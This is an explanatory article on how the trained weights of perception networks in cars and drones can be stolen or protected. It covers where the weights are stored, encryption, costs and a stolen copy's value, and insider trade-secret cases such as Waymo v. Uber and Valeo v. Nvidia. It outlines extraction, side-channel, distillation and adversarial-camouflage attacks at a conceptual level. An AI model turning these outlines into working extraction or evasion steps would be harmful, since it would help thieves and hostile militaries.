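# Theft and protection of neural network weights in the perception systems of vehicles and drones

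## What does a perception network consist of, and what could be stolen?

A perception network is a neural network that turns data from cameras, radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of the surroundings, or directly into driving or flight decisions. Self-driving cars, cars with driver assistance and autonomous drones all depend on such networks. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic that uses constants, called weights, learned from examples during training. Most of the value of that training is in the weights, which fit in an ordinary file. Because the network has to run inside the vehicle, the maker gives every buyer a copy of that file, and anyone who recovers a crashed drone may also get one.

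### From a camera frame to a driving decision

A camera frame enters the network as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for its red, green and blue values. The first layers respond to small patterns, such as an edge between light and dark. Later layers combine those responses into larger shapes, such as a wheel or a kerb. The last layers produce what a driving program needs: a box around each object with its type and distance, the course of the lane lines, and the area of free road. According to Tesla's *AI & Robotics*, an undated page that seems to describe an earlier generation of its software, a full build had 48 networks, which together produced 1,000 separate sets of predictions at each time step. Some networks processed images from one camera each to classify pixels, find objects and estimate depth. Others merged the video from all cameras into a view from above, with the road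 layout and the objects in three dimensions.

In an end-to-end system, a single jointly trained network turns sensor data into a planned path. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) is a well-documented example. One part converts images from several cameras into tokens, short lists of numbers that a language model can process. A language model then uses these tokens and the car's recent motion to generate a brief explanation of what the car should do and why. A final part produces an acceleration and a curvature for each of 64 steps, a tenth of a second apart, which sets the car's path for about the next six seconds. In road tests, the whole sequence took 99 milliseconds.

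A network's architecture is the number and kind of its layers and how they connect. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) describes the reasoning part of Alpamayo 1 as a stack of 36 transformer blocks, the standard building block of today's language models. Nvidia has described the design publicly, as companies and universities do with many architectures, so anyone can build the same stack, but its output is meaningless without trained weights.

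Training assets are what a company needs to recreate the network: recorded data, labels, the rules for the labellers, training code, simulators and saved intermediate versions. For Alpamayo-R1, Nvidia started from a language model already trained on 3.7 million questions and answers about images and video. It then added driving scenes in which software and human labellers had followed fixed rules to link each driving decision to a visible cause. Tesla gets much of its raw data from customers' cars. *Tesla AI Capacity Expansion* (Patel and Kostovic, 2023) describes clips that each hold 45 to 60 seconds of video, motion and position data.

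### What a weight is, and how large the file gets

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b (the bias), and passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not:

y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Suppose a neuron takes the brightness of three neighbouring pixels as input, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and has the weights 1, 0 and −1 and a bias of −0.2. At the right-hand edge of a white lane marking, the pixels might read 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The sum is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the neuron responds. On even grey asphalt, with 0.5 in all three places, the sum is −0.2 and the output is zero. Swapping the first and third weights leaves the arrangement unchanged but makes the neuron respond to the left-hand edge instead of the right-hand one.

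Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, write a whole layer in the same way, as f(a) = g(Aa + B), where a is the list of inputs, A the table of weights, B the list of biases, and g the step that replaces negative totals with zero. Image networks often use fewer weights through convolution, in which a small window slides over the whole picture and applies the same weights everywhere. On a colour picture, a window of three pixels by three needs 27 weights and a bias.

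Training sets the weights automatically. Each step runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the label, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The new weight is the old weight minus η times s, where s is the rate at which the error changes as the weight increases, and η is a small step size. The process repeats over a very large number of examples.

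The size of the file depends on the number of weights and the space each one takes. A 16-bit number takes two bytes and can represent 65,536 different values, while an 8-bit number takes one byte and can represent 256. Engineers often train with 16-bit numbers and round to 8 bits for the vehicle, which halves the file and usually reduces accuracy only slightly. A compact object detector for a small drone, with about 5 million weights at two bytes each, takes up about 10 megabytes, no more than a few photographs.

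Cars now carry far larger networks. The Chinese carmaker Li Auto has a model with more than 4 billion weights on its vehicles, and its competitor Xpeng was preparing one with 7 billion, according to KrASIA's *China's automakers race toward large AI models for assisted driving*. At one byte per weight, these would take up about 4 and 7 gigabytes. Tesla launched version 15 of its Full Self-Driving software in the United States in November 2026, and the network grew from about 1 billion weights to about 10 billion, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *马斯克称特斯拉FSD v15实景视图仅动用AI4芯片一个TRIP加速器一半算力* (2026). That network would take up about 10 gigabytes at one byte per weight and 20 at two. *FlashDrive* (2026) reduced a 10-billion-weight version of Alpamayo to 4 bits per weight, or about 5 gigabytes, with almost no change in accuracy. Copying a 10-gigabyte file to a USB drive that writes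 500 megabytes per second takes 20 seconds.

### Why the network runs on board, and where its weights lie

A maker could keep the file to itself by running the network in a data centre and sending the vehicle only commands. Parsa, Han and Choi (2026), in *Can the Cloud Drive?*, calculated what this would take in New York City. For immediate control, they allow 100 milliseconds from sensor to decision, during which a car at 100 km/h travels nearly three metres. Sending the raw data from six cameras, a lidar and a radar requires an upload speed of 50 to 200 megabits per second, while a 5G user can expect 10 to 50. Slower deliberation, for which they allow 300 milliseconds, could run remotely, but only if the car has its own neural network on board as a fallback. Connections also drop in tunnels, and military drones may face jamming.

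They project that by about 2028, the early image layers could stay in the car while the large language part runs elsewhere, connected over 6G. Buyers, who now hold the whole network, would then hold only part of it.

The network therefore runs on an edge device, a computer in the vehicle or drone rather than in a data centre. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 71 studies, notes that such devices are short of computing power, memory, energy and storage. An accelerator, a chip or part of a chip built to run neural networks fast, does most of the arithmetic. It is usually a graphics processor (GPU) or a neural processing unit. Tesla's HW4 computer, also known as AI4, has two main chips with three accelerator cores each. Patel and Kostovic describe each core as a grid of 96 by 96 units, running at 2.2 billion cycles a second. Each unit computes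 the neuron's sum described above by multiplying an input by a weight and adding the product to a running total.

Before a network can run on an accelerator, a compiler has to translate it for that chip. The compiler merges steps, converts the weights to the chip's number format and sorts them into blocks in the order the chip will need them. Tesla's FSD version 14.3 came with a rewrite based on MLIR, a toolkit for building compilers, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite*. A thief would therefore find the weights in a car laid out for one chip and perhaps rounded, while the version that engineers would train further stays with the maker.

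Between training and the road, the weights lie in five places:

| Place | What lies there | Who might reach it |
|---|---|---|
| The maker's servers | Original weights, earlier versions, training assets | Employees, contractors, intruders |
| The update download | Compiled weights, in transit | Anyone who can intercept the download or pass for a vehicle |
| Flash storage in the vehicle | Compiled weights, even with the power off | Whoever holds the vehicle or drone |
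| Main memory | Compiled weights, while the network runs | Whoever controls the operating system or can tap the memory chips |
| The accelerator's internal memory | A small block of weights at a time | Hardly anyone directly; power use and radio emissions may give something away |

Patel and Kostovic put HW4's flash storage at 256 gigabytes and its main memory at 16 gigabytes per chip, which agrees with the 32-gigabyte total that Electrek (2026) gives. The three accelerator cores on a chip have only about 100 megabytes of internal memory in total, and intermediate results take up part of that. A 10-gigabyte network is a hundred times larger, so the accelerator has to keep fetching it from main memory, block by block, while the car drives. In many edge devices the ordinary processor shares main memory with the accelerator, and anyone who controls the operating system can read unencrypted weights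 there, as Naskar (2026) shows in *Tessera*, a design for protecting them.

Encryption scrambles a file with a key, a long random number, and the result looks like noise without the key. Some methods use the same key to encrypt and decrypt. Others use a pair, where anyone may know the public key but only the holder of the private key can decrypt what was encrypted with it. Naskar's design combines the two methods. The developer encrypts the weights with a random 256-bit key, then encrypts that key with the public key of one particular device, whose private key is stored in fuses inside the chip. A copy of the file is useless on any other device. A digital signature lets the vehicle check that a file comes from the maker and that nobody has altered it. The maker uses its private key to compute a short number from the file, and the vehicle checks that number with the public key. A signature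 doesn't hide the file's contents, but it helps to keep a thief's own program off the vehicle, where it could read the weights.

A plain checksum doesn't prevent tampering, since anyone can recompute it. *Autonomous Vehicle Security* (2024) recounts that in 2016 researchers at Tencent's Keen Security Lab altered a Tesla's firmware, adjusted the checksum and got the car to install the result. Encrypted weights can still be exposed, because accelerators compute on unencrypted numbers. The vehicle therefore has to contain the key, and the weights have to be decrypted somewhere inside it.

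### Who might take the network, and what they would want

Much of the thinking about weight theft concerns large models in data centres. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarises a report that this security company's chief executive wrote with the research institute RAND. It counts 38 distinct methods of attack and considers thieves from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. These thieves must first gain access to the computer that holds the weights, whereas a car's buyer already owns it, may open it, and can work on it unobserved for months. The buyer may also be a rival's laboratory. In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) extracted firmware and decryption keys from an Nvidia chip of a type that Tesla's Autopilot has used, an attack that required physical access to the chip.

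Someone who captures a drone is in a similar position, except that the machine may be damaged and the captor may well be a state with a chip laboratory. An insider needs no vehicle. Engineers and contractors work with the original weights and the training assets every day, but to steal them they must get the files out unnoticed. An outsider who only observes tries to infer the file's contents without reading it, either by recording what goes into the network and what comes out, or by measuring the chip's power use or radio emissions from close by.

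These people may end up with an exact copy, which has the same weights as the original, or a working copy, which has different weights and performs about as well. Inputs and outputs alone can never prove that a copy is exact because, as Jagielski and colleagues explain, different weights can produce the same results. For example, doubling the lane-marking neuron's weights and bias and halving the weight that the next layer applies to its output leaves every result the same. An observer can at best obtain a network that agrees with the original on every possible input. Among copies that fall short of this, Jagielski and colleagues distinguish those with high fidelity, which reproduce most of the original's answers, including its mistakes, from those that merely do the task accurately.

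The line between exact and working copies is less sharp than the definitions suggest, because a thief can alter stolen weights. In *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) removed 39.4% of the weights of a 10-billion-weight Alpamayo network and left the rest unchanged. The smaller network still drove competitively in simulation without any retraining. It is no longer an exact copy, although all of its ability comes from the original.

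The kind of copy a thief needs depends on the motive. A manufacturer of cloned products with the same chip and cameras wants an exact copy because it runs without changes. An attacker looking for scenes that the network misreads, such as an army that wants to hide its vehicles from enemy drones, wants an exact copy because it makes the same mistakes as the original, though a high-fidelity copy would also serve. A competing carmaker needs only a working copy that drives well on its own hardware, and the original owner may find this kind of copying harder to prove.

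A competitor who plans beyond one product wants the training assets. Stolen weights capture the network only at one point in its development. The thief can adjust them with his own recordings, but to move to other cameras, another country's road signs or a larger architecture, he would want the data, the labels, the code and a record of what the engineers tried and abandoned. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) points out that such know-how, unlike weights, is seldom in a single file. It is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it. Taking a car apart yields almost none of this, so a thief who wants it has to go through the company's staff or servers.

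## What does such a network cost to make, and what is a stolen copy worth?

Most of the cost of a perception network goes to engineers, recordings and experiments, and only a small part goes to the training run that produces the final weights. Momenta, a Chinese supplier of driving software, had to publish its costs before it listed its shares in Hong Kong in July 2026. It spent 1,869 million yuan, about $260 million, on research and development in 2025. According to 网易's *Momenta's IPO*, an article on the company's prospectus, 843 million of that went to staff, 665 million to computing infrastructure, cloud storage and training platforms, and 164 million to running and testing its cars. A thief of the weights pays none of this. A copy can be worth far less to him than the network cost its maker, or far more if he is at war with the maker's customer.

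### Data, labels and tests

A company that collects data with its own test cars pays for vehicles, drivers and storage. NVIDIA's *Training AI for Self-Driving Vehicles* (about 2017) assumes 100 cars with five cameras each, driving eight hours every working day for a year. They would record over a million hours of video, or 204 petabytes (204 million gigabytes) before any reduction. A carmaker can instead collect recordings from customers' cars, but then it has to pay to transmit them. One leading supplier of driving software spent a nine-figure sum in yuan, or at least $14 million, on transmission every year, according to KrASIA's *China’s automakers pour billions into AI compute race, chasing Tesla’s lead* (apparently autumn 2024).

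Most driving is uneventful, so most recordings teach a network nothing new. KrASIA quotes Elon Musk's estimate that one mile in 10,000 is useful for training. Li Auto reported that only 3% of its 800,000 customers supplied high-quality data. By June 2026, Momenta had picked about 100 million valuable clips from 13 billion kilometres of driving, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). That is about one clip every 130 kilometres. A newcomer can buy computers quickly, but needs a large fleet or a lot of time to collect that many rare events.

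Published figures for labelling are harder to find. Suppose NVIDIA's imaginary fleet kept one image per second from each camera, about 3.7 billion in all, and labellers worked on one in a thousand. At ten minutes per image and $10 an hour, the labels would cost about $6 million. End-to-end networks need fewer labels of this kind. XPeng's VLA 2.0, which now drives its cars, learns from records of how millions of people steered and braked, and these replace many of the labels. Xianming Liu, who runs the company's autonomous driving work, explained this in an interview for Electrek's *Xpeng spends $500M/year on AI training to beat Tesla FSD* (2026).

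The closest published figure for the cost of safety testing is the 164 million yuan Momenta spent on operating and testing its fleet, under 9% of its research budget. Testing's true share is probably higher, because developers do much of it in simulators, which Momenta may count as computing. Waymo, for example, had driven 3 million miles on real roads and a billion in simulation by 2017, as NVIDIA noted at the time.

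### Why the final training run is a small part

Engineers train many networks that never reach a car, because they compare versions with different architectures, mixes of data or training methods. NVIDIA, which sells machines for this work, calculated what a team of 30 would need to run six experiments at a time, each finishing within a week. For the largest of the three networks it considered, the team would need 142 machines with eight GPUs each. In a year, the team could complete about 300 training runs using 10 million GPU hours. At $2 per GPU hour, that would cost $20 million, or about $64,000 for a single run of about 32,000 GPU hours.

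Real budgets show a similar pattern, though the best evidence is from companies that make general AI models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three such companies spent on computing for research with the estimated cost of training the models they released. Those final runs made up 9.6% of the total at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to trial runs, artificial training data and models the companies never released. If the same shares held at Momenta, its final runs in 2025 would have cost at most 64 to 150 million yuan, or 3 to 8% of its research budget.

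One much lower-level figure for driving networks has circulated for years. Tesla gives 70,000 GPU hours as the training time for a full build of its 48 networks. The figure is old. InsideEVs' *What's Behind Tesla's Neural Network For Autopilot And Self-Driving?* quoted it when Tesla's fleet had nearly a million vehicles, which points to about 2020. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024), in *BarraCUDA*, a conference talk on reading weights from a chip's radio emissions, put the cost of those hours at about $3.5 million. That implies a price of $50 per GPU hour, far above what GPU time costs:

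| Price per GPU hour | Basis | Cost of 70,000 GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| $0.63 | Purchase price of an eight-GPU server ($133,000, from KrASIA) spread over three years, without electricity or staff | $44,000 |
| $1.50 | Low rental price assumed by Denain and Wu | $105,000 |
| $2.00 | Within the same range | $140,000 |
| $3.00 | High rental price assumed by Denain and Wu | $210,000 |
| $4.00 | A third above that range | $280,000 |
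| $50.00 | Implied by Horvath and colleagues | $3,500,000 |

For $3.5 million, a company could buy 26 of the servers in the top row, finish the build in two weeks and keep the machines. The talk's prices are also inconsistent, since its estimate of the computing needed for an attack works out at about 13 cents an hour, though on a cheaper consumer card. A fair price for Tesla's build is therefore between $100,000 and $300,000. By autumn 2024, according to KrASIA, Tesla had computing power equal to about 67,500 Nvidia H100 GPUs. That is enough to repeat the whole build in little more than an hour.

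Networks have grown a great deal since then, so the old figure doesn't give the cost of a current one. A rough estimate is possible for XPeng, because Electrek reports that each new version of VLA 2.0 trains on over four trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight and token, two to run the network and four to work out the corrections. Combined with the formula that Denain and Wu use, this gives:

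cost = 6 × N × D ÷ (P × u × 3,600) × p

Here N is the number of weights, D the number of tokens, P a GPU's peak speed in operations per second, u the fraction of that peak it reaches in practice, and p the price per GPU hour. Training a model with 7 billion weights, like the one XPeng was preparing for its cars, on four trillion tokens requires about 1.7 × 10²³ operations. Denain and Wu give Nvidia's H800 a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, of which it reaches 15 to 35% in practice. The run would take 135,000 to 315,000 GPU hours and cost between $200,000 and $950,000.

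XPeng's actual spending is far higher. In June 2026, Liu confirmed to Electrek that he spends roughly 300 million yuan (about $41 million) a month on training. The single run estimated above would use about 2% of that. The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, which improves a network by trial and error and uses GPUs less efficiently. XPeng may also train a larger model in the data centre than the one it puts in the car, but even with ten times as many weights, the run would cost less than a quarter of a month's budget.

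### What companies spend now

XPeng spends 300 million yuan a month on training, nearly a third of its research budget. That budget, which also covers new cars and humanoid robots, was 2.85 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *小鹏三季度收入创新高仍亏8.7亿，四季度要卖近17万辆能否兑现* (2026).

Li Auto had 5.39 exaflops of computing power in August 2024, an exaflop being a billion billion operations per second. KrASIA lists 390 servers at 950,000 yuan each for one exaflop, which comes to about 370 million yuan (it gives the total as 3.7 billion, which must be a mistake). At that price, Li Auto's computers would have cost about 2 billion yuan to buy.

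The British company Wayve made a lot of progress with much less money. It made a pre-tax loss of £62 million in the year to August 2024, when it had 263 staff, according to Tech.eu's *Wayve sees leap in headcount to 650, amid expansion into new markets* (2025). That is about what XPeng now spends on training in two months. Wayve now has much more money, having raised a total of $2.8 billion by July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026). Waymo's costs are harder to determine because its owner, Alphabet, reports them together with those of its other small ventures.

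The networks in small drones are at the other end of the scale. A detector with 5 million weights that needed 200 GPU hours of training would cost $300 to $600 in computing at Denain and Wu's prices. A company that builds such a detector from public images and a standard architecture may have little worth stealing. An army that has trained the same architecture on thousands of its own aerial recordings of enemy vehicles in fog, at night and under camouflage nets has a network that no competitor can buy, even though its computing bill may be just as small.

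### What a thief gains

The simplest measure of a stolen copy's value to a carmaker is the licence fee it saves. Momenta earned 607 million yuan from licences in the first half of 2026, while carmakers installed its software in about 321,000 more cars. That comes to roughly 1,900 yuan ($270) per car, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same vehicles. A manufacturer that put a stolen copy into 100,000 cars would save about 190 million yuan, a tenth of what Momenta spent on research in 2025.

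The same accounts show that carmakers paid Momenta another 995 million yuan for technical development, which 网易 describes as engineering work for a car model before production starts. Carmakers therefore paid more to have the software fitted to their cars than to use it. A thief avoids the licence fee but has to fit the software himself, without help from the engineers who know the network.

Volkswagen became the first outside customer for XPeng's VLA 2.0 in February 2026 and plans to use it in cars from 2027, according to TechNode's *Volkswagen becomes launch customer for XPeng's VLA 2.0 model* (2026). XPeng's accounts include the fee in "services and other" rather than listing it separately. That category brought in 2.65 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, with a gross margin of 67.1%. The margin on cars was 13.1%, as 凤凰网 reports. The services margin had been 75.1% a quarter earlier,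 when XPeng reached a milestone in its development work for Volkswagen. Selling technology that XPeng has already developed for itself costs it little, so most of any fee it loses to a thief would have been profit. In October 2026, XPeng set up a business to sell its technology to carmakers around the world, according to 黄 (2026), in *何小鹏：预计11月月销将首次超6万辆，人形机器人明年二季度对外发布*. It now has more to lose from copying than when it built the network only for its own cars.

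Company valuations are a much weaker guide. Investors valued Wayve at $8.6 billion in February 2026 (Vimal, 2026, *Wayve raises $1.2bn Series D*), but they were buying a share in its staff, data and future contracts as well as its current weights. Mercedes-Benz agreed in September 2026 to put Wayve's system into production cars within two years (Lambert, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars within 2 years*). Mercedes-Benz is also a customer and shareholder of Momenta. A carmaker that can choose between suppliers won't pay any of them the full cost of development, and it has less reason to risk stealing their weights.

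A competitor can also run his own recordings through a stolen network and train a new network to give the same answers, a method called distillation. The answers contain more information than ordinary labels. A human labeller marks a blurred figure at the roadside as a pedestrian, while the stolen network might rate it 70% pedestrian, 25% cyclist and 5% signpost. The new network also learns from these scores which objects look alike. The competitor ends up with a working copy for his own cameras and chip, and he can improve it with his own data. Makers of language models already have to deal with distillation. Denain and Wu cite a report by Anthropic that MiniMax had collected over 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude for this purpose, using only its answers. A thief who has the weights can run the network as often as his computers allow without the owner noticing, and can also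 train his own network to imitate the outputs of its inner layers.

Someone who wants to deceive the network needs a copy to test against. With the weights, an attacker can calculate how changing each pixel would affect the network's output, much as training does for each weight, and find the changes to an image that would most reduce the network's confidence that it shows a tank. Without them, he has to estimate this from many trials, and he may get few if he can only test against drones in flight. The value of the copy depends on what the deception protects. If it helps him design a camouflage pattern that saves one armoured vehicle, the copy could be worth several million dollars to him, even if the detector cost $500 to train.

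The weights also help an army learn what its enemy can do. It can run the network on pictures of its own equipment and measure at what distance, from what angle and in what weather the network stops recognising that equipment. A carmaker can similarly compare a rival's network with its own on its collection of difficult scenes. It could learn much of this lawfully by buying and driving the rival's car, so the weights mainly save time and let it test scenes too dangerous to try on a road.

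### Why a copy may be worth less than it cost

A network is trained on images from particular cameras in particular positions. If a thief's cameras sit lower or have a wider angle, lane lines and cars appear in places and sizes that were rare in those images. This mismatch used to be a strong argument that stolen weights were of little use to another carmaker, but the argument has weakened as companies train one network for many vehicles. XPeng already sends its system to more than 20 models, and Liu told Electrek that one or two more for Volkswagen would be nothing new. The British Business Bank, an investor in Wayve, describes Wayve's software as independent of the vehicle and able to use a car's existing sensors. A thief still lacks the original training data, which developers can use to help adapt the network to each new car.

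The chip remains an obstacle, because a competitor with a different accelerator would have to recover the network's structure from the compiled file and recompile it for its own chip. Even Volkswagen, which has XPeng's cooperation, will use XPeng's chip as well as its model, according to Burnett's *Xpeng will supply AI chips to Volkswagen for 2026 China EVs*. A maker of cloned products can avoid the problem if the original uses a chip anyone can buy, such as one of Nvidia's, but not if it uses one that Tesla makes only for itself. The chip hardly matters for a test bench, because an attacker can run the network slowly on ordinary computers.

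Weights also lose value over time. Momenta began to put its R7 model into cars in the third quarter of 2026. In the company's own tests, R7 was up to about 25 times better than its predecessor, R6, in certain safety scenarios. Those are presumably the scenarios with the largest gains, and R6 still works, but a competitor who stole it and spent a year fitting it to a new car would enter the market with an outdated product. Know-how can also become outdated if a better architecture replaces the one it applies to, a question that also arises in the trade-secret case CreateAI v. Bot Auto. The cost of replacing a network falls as well. XPeng reported that the efficiency of a single training job rose by 4,360% within 12 months, partly because it raised GPU utilization from 40% to 90%. If a rival makes even a fraction of that progress, training its own network soon becomes cheaper, and stealing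 one saves it less.

According to the British Business Bank, carmakers that license Wayve's software can adapt and improve their models with its tools for fleet data, evaluation and simulation. A thief who takes the file from a car has none of these. If he retrains the network, he can't easily tell whether a change that improves its behaviour at roundabouts has made it worse at level crossings, because he lacks the owner's tests. He would also struggle to explain to a safety authority how he developed the network. These problems matter most to a large carmaker, which has to support its cars for years, and may not matter to a seller of cheap cloned drones.

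Finally, some capable driving networks are free. Nvidia has published Alpamayo's weights, which allowed researchers to prune and compress the network. The licence initially covered only non-commercial use, but anyone prepared to steal a network is unlikely to respect it. The American company comma.ai publishes openpilot, driver-assistance software that includes a trained network. Owners can add it to some 300 car models with a device the company sells, though they have to keep watching the road. A start-up or university that wants a network to learn from can therefore begin with one of these at no cost and no legal risk. For a carmaker, a stolen copy is worth only what it offers beyond these free networks. That may still be a lot, since neither comes with the years of testing and correction behind a product that drives a million cars.

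Free models are little use to an attacker who wants to know where one particular network fails. Some deceptions that work on one network also work on others, but he can't rely on this, and a network with different weights may recognise the vehicle he is trying to hide. He doesn't need to improve the copy, gain approval for it or support it for years. It loses value to him only when the owner retrains the network and removes the weaknesses he has found. If an army captures a drone and its enemy keeps flying the same version for months, the copy keeps its full value throughout.

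## What have insiders taken from driving companies, and how are training assets guarded?

In the best-known thefts from driving companies, engineers took source code, circuit board designs and internal documents, usually before they left for a competitor. Neither prosecutors nor owners listed trained weights among the stolen material in any of the cases below. Weights could still be at risk, because their theft is harder to notice than most of these thefts were. The cases show how insiders get material out and which safeguards they got past.

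### Engineers who left Google, Apple and Tesla

Anthony Levandowski helped found Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo. He left in early 2016 for Otto, a truck company he had started, and Uber bought Otto that year for $680 million. Waymo sued Uber in 2017, after a parts supplier accidentally sent Waymo a drawing of an Uber lidar circuit board that resembled Waymo's own. Waymo alleged that Levandowski had downloaded 14,000 documents before leaving. His lawyer replied that he had done so as an authorised employee and had never taken them to Uber, KQED reported. Uber denied using them. Uber settled in February 2018 by giving Waymo's owner, Alphabet, $245 million in Uber shares, according to Gizmodo.

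A grand jury charged Levandowski with 33 counts in 2019. He pleaded guilty to one, the theft of an internal tracking document. In August 2020, a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison and, according to CNN, called it the biggest trade secret crime he had ever seen. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021. No court decided whether Uber had used any of the files.

Apple's car project, since abandoned, led to three prosecutions. Xiaolang Zhang resigned at the end of April 2018 and went to work for the Chinese carmaker Xpeng. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Apple then found that his network activity had jumped in his last three days, mostly because he was downloading from the project's databases. Fortune (2022) reported that cameras had also recorded him taking circuit boards and a server from the laboratory. Zhang pleaded guilty to one count of trade secret theft, which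 rested on a single file, a 25-page document with drawings of a circuit board. A judge sentenced him to 120 days in prison, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Apple Engineer Sentenced to 4 Months for Trade Secrets Theft* (2024).

Prosecutors charged a second engineer, Jizhong Chen, in January 2019 over files that included manuals and schematics (Laursen, *Apple Engineer Accused of Stealing Autonomous Car Secrets*, 2019). Chen told Apple he had taken photographs to support applications for other jobs within the company. Apple suspended him when it learned he was applying to a Chinese competitor, and agents arrested him before he could board a flight to China (Caixin Global, 2019). The lawyer for both men said neither had passed Apple's material to anyone else (MacRumors, 2019). Chen still had no trial date in August 2022.

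The case against Weibao Wang involves the most software. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Apple Employee Charged With Theft Of Trade Secrets*, he accepted a job with the American subsidiary of a Chinese company in November 2017 but waited four months to tell Apple he was leaving. Apple checked its access logs after his last day and found that he had opened large amounts of confidential material shortly before he left. Agents searched his home in June 2018 and found a large amount of Apple's data. He told them he had no plans to travel, but flew to Guangzhou that night. The indictment, made public in 2023, covers the entire source code of Apple's autonomous system, its programs for tracking objects and planning movements, and its hardware designs. No court has tested these allegations. If they are true, Apple checked the logs very late, because prosecutors date the theft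 of the source code to August 2016, 20 months before Wang left.

In March 2019, Tesla sued Guangzhi Cao, an engineer who had left its Autopilot team for a competitor, Xpeng. Cao admitted uploading Autopilot source code to his personal iCloud account but said he had deleted it and given nothing to Xpeng. Tesla did not sue Xpeng. It settled with Cao in 2021, and he paid the company an undisclosed sum. Also in 2019, a Shenzhen court sentenced a former employee of the drone maker DJI to six months in prison for posting source code for its agricultural drones publicly on GitHub.

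### Valeo's code on a shared screen

Nvidia and the French supplier Valeo were working on a parking system for Mercedes-Benz. Valeo provided ultrasonic sensors, which measure distance by timing echoes, and Nvidia was writing the software. In 2021 a Valeo engineer, Mohammad Moniruzzaman, joined Nvidia to work on the same project. During a video meeting with his former colleagues in March 2022, he closed a presentation without ending the screen share. They saw one of Valeo's source code files on his screen, in a folder named "ValeoDocs", and took a screenshot.

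According to Valeo's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2023), an audit then showed that he had copied all of its parking and driver-assistance code, more than 27,000 files totaling over 6 gigabytes, in April 2021, four months before he left. He had also kept documents that Valeo used to teach its engineers how the code worked. German police found the code and the documents on his Nvidia computers, and he admitted the theft. A German court convicted him in September 2023 of unlawfully acquiring, using and disclosing trade secrets.

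Valeo also had to prove that Nvidia had benefited. Nvidia said that the engineer had acted alone, dismissed him and tried to remove his contributions from its software. Valeo replied that removing them was unrealistic because other engineers had reworked each one through 10 to 30 rounds of review. In August 2025 a federal judge in California sent claims over four of the alleged secrets to trial, at least in part, and rejected claims over three others for lack of evidence, according to Midpage's *Valeo Schalter und Sensoren GmbH v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Settles Trade Secrets Case Over Engineer Who Stole Data* (2025) reported that the companies settled in December 2025, a month before the trial was due to start, and did not disclose the terms. The settlement left open what Nvidia gained from the engineer's proven theft.

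The material Valeo described is mostly ordinary program code, such as code for following echoes or calculating an object's position from several distances. Engineers can search such code for a colleague's contributions. But if a company had used stolen weights to train its own network, it could not find and delete their influence line by line. It would probably have to retrain from a version made before the theft.

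### CreateAI v. Bot Auto and the value of labelling rules

In September 2026, a Texas appeals court considered whether methods for making training data are still useful to a rival that uses a different kind of network. Xiaodi Hou co-founded the self-driving truck company TuSimple, which dismissed him as chief executive in October 2022. He started a competitor, Bot Auto, the following year. TuSimple closed its American business, moved into animation and video games, and renamed itself CreateAI. It sued Bot Auto in October 2024 and asked for a temporary injunction, which would restrict Bot Auto until the case was over. The trial judge refused after a two-day hearing, and CreateAI appealed.

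CreateAI's trade secret claims included its methods for sorting and labelling road data. TuSimple had used convolutional networks, which slide small windows of weights across an image. According to Bot Auto's *Brief of Appellee* (2025), workers in China drew a rectangle around each person or car in the training images. TuSimple had separate networks for camera and lidar data, so it had to collect and label data for each and combine their outputs with further software.

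Bot Auto used one transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, for all its sensors. It trained the network largely without labels by hiding one image in a sequence and rewarding the network for correctly guessing what was missing. The hidden image is the right answer, so nobody has to label objects by drawing rectangles around them. Hou testified that TuSimple's recordings had no value for Bot Auto either, because they came from different sensors and were in a different format.

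CreateAI pointed out that both companies sorted some of their data into "red" and "green" classes. The court concluded that this broad similarity did not show that Bot Auto had taken TuSimple's far more detailed system. *What happens to a trade secret when technology moves on?* (Brown, 2026) reports that the court also found that the evidence supported Bot Auto's argument that rules written for the old networks were of little use to the new one.

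The evidence on this point was one-sided. Hou had built both systems, but he had an obvious interest in the outcome. CreateAI's only witness was its chief executive, who had joined as finance chief and had never written any of its source code. According to Bot Auto, the chief executive admitted he had no evidence that anyone had taken a document to Bot Auto, and CreateAI never examined the source code that Bot Auto had made available to it.

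Bot Auto also overstated some of its technical argument. The company dated the public availability of transformers to late 2022, but Google researchers had published the design in 2017. A box drawn around a pedestrian describes the picture regardless of which network learns from it, so a transformer can learn from it too. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 is built around a transformer, and its human labellers still followed fixed rules. Companies also need labelled scenes to test their networks, however they trained them. The case therefore supports the narrower conclusion that rules for drawing millions of boxes lose much of their value when a network needs few boxes. A thief may still want the labels or rules for rare and dangerous scenes.

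The appeal court considered only whether the trial judge had abused her discretion on preliminary evidence, and it did not decide CreateAI's claim for damages. As Brown stresses, the ruling did not establish that outdated technology loses trade secret protection. The court also relied on other grounds, including the absence of irreparable injury and problems with secrecy. For example, it remarked that sensors on the outside of a truck could be "no more secret than side-view mirrors", and TuSimple had shown its sensor positions to investors.

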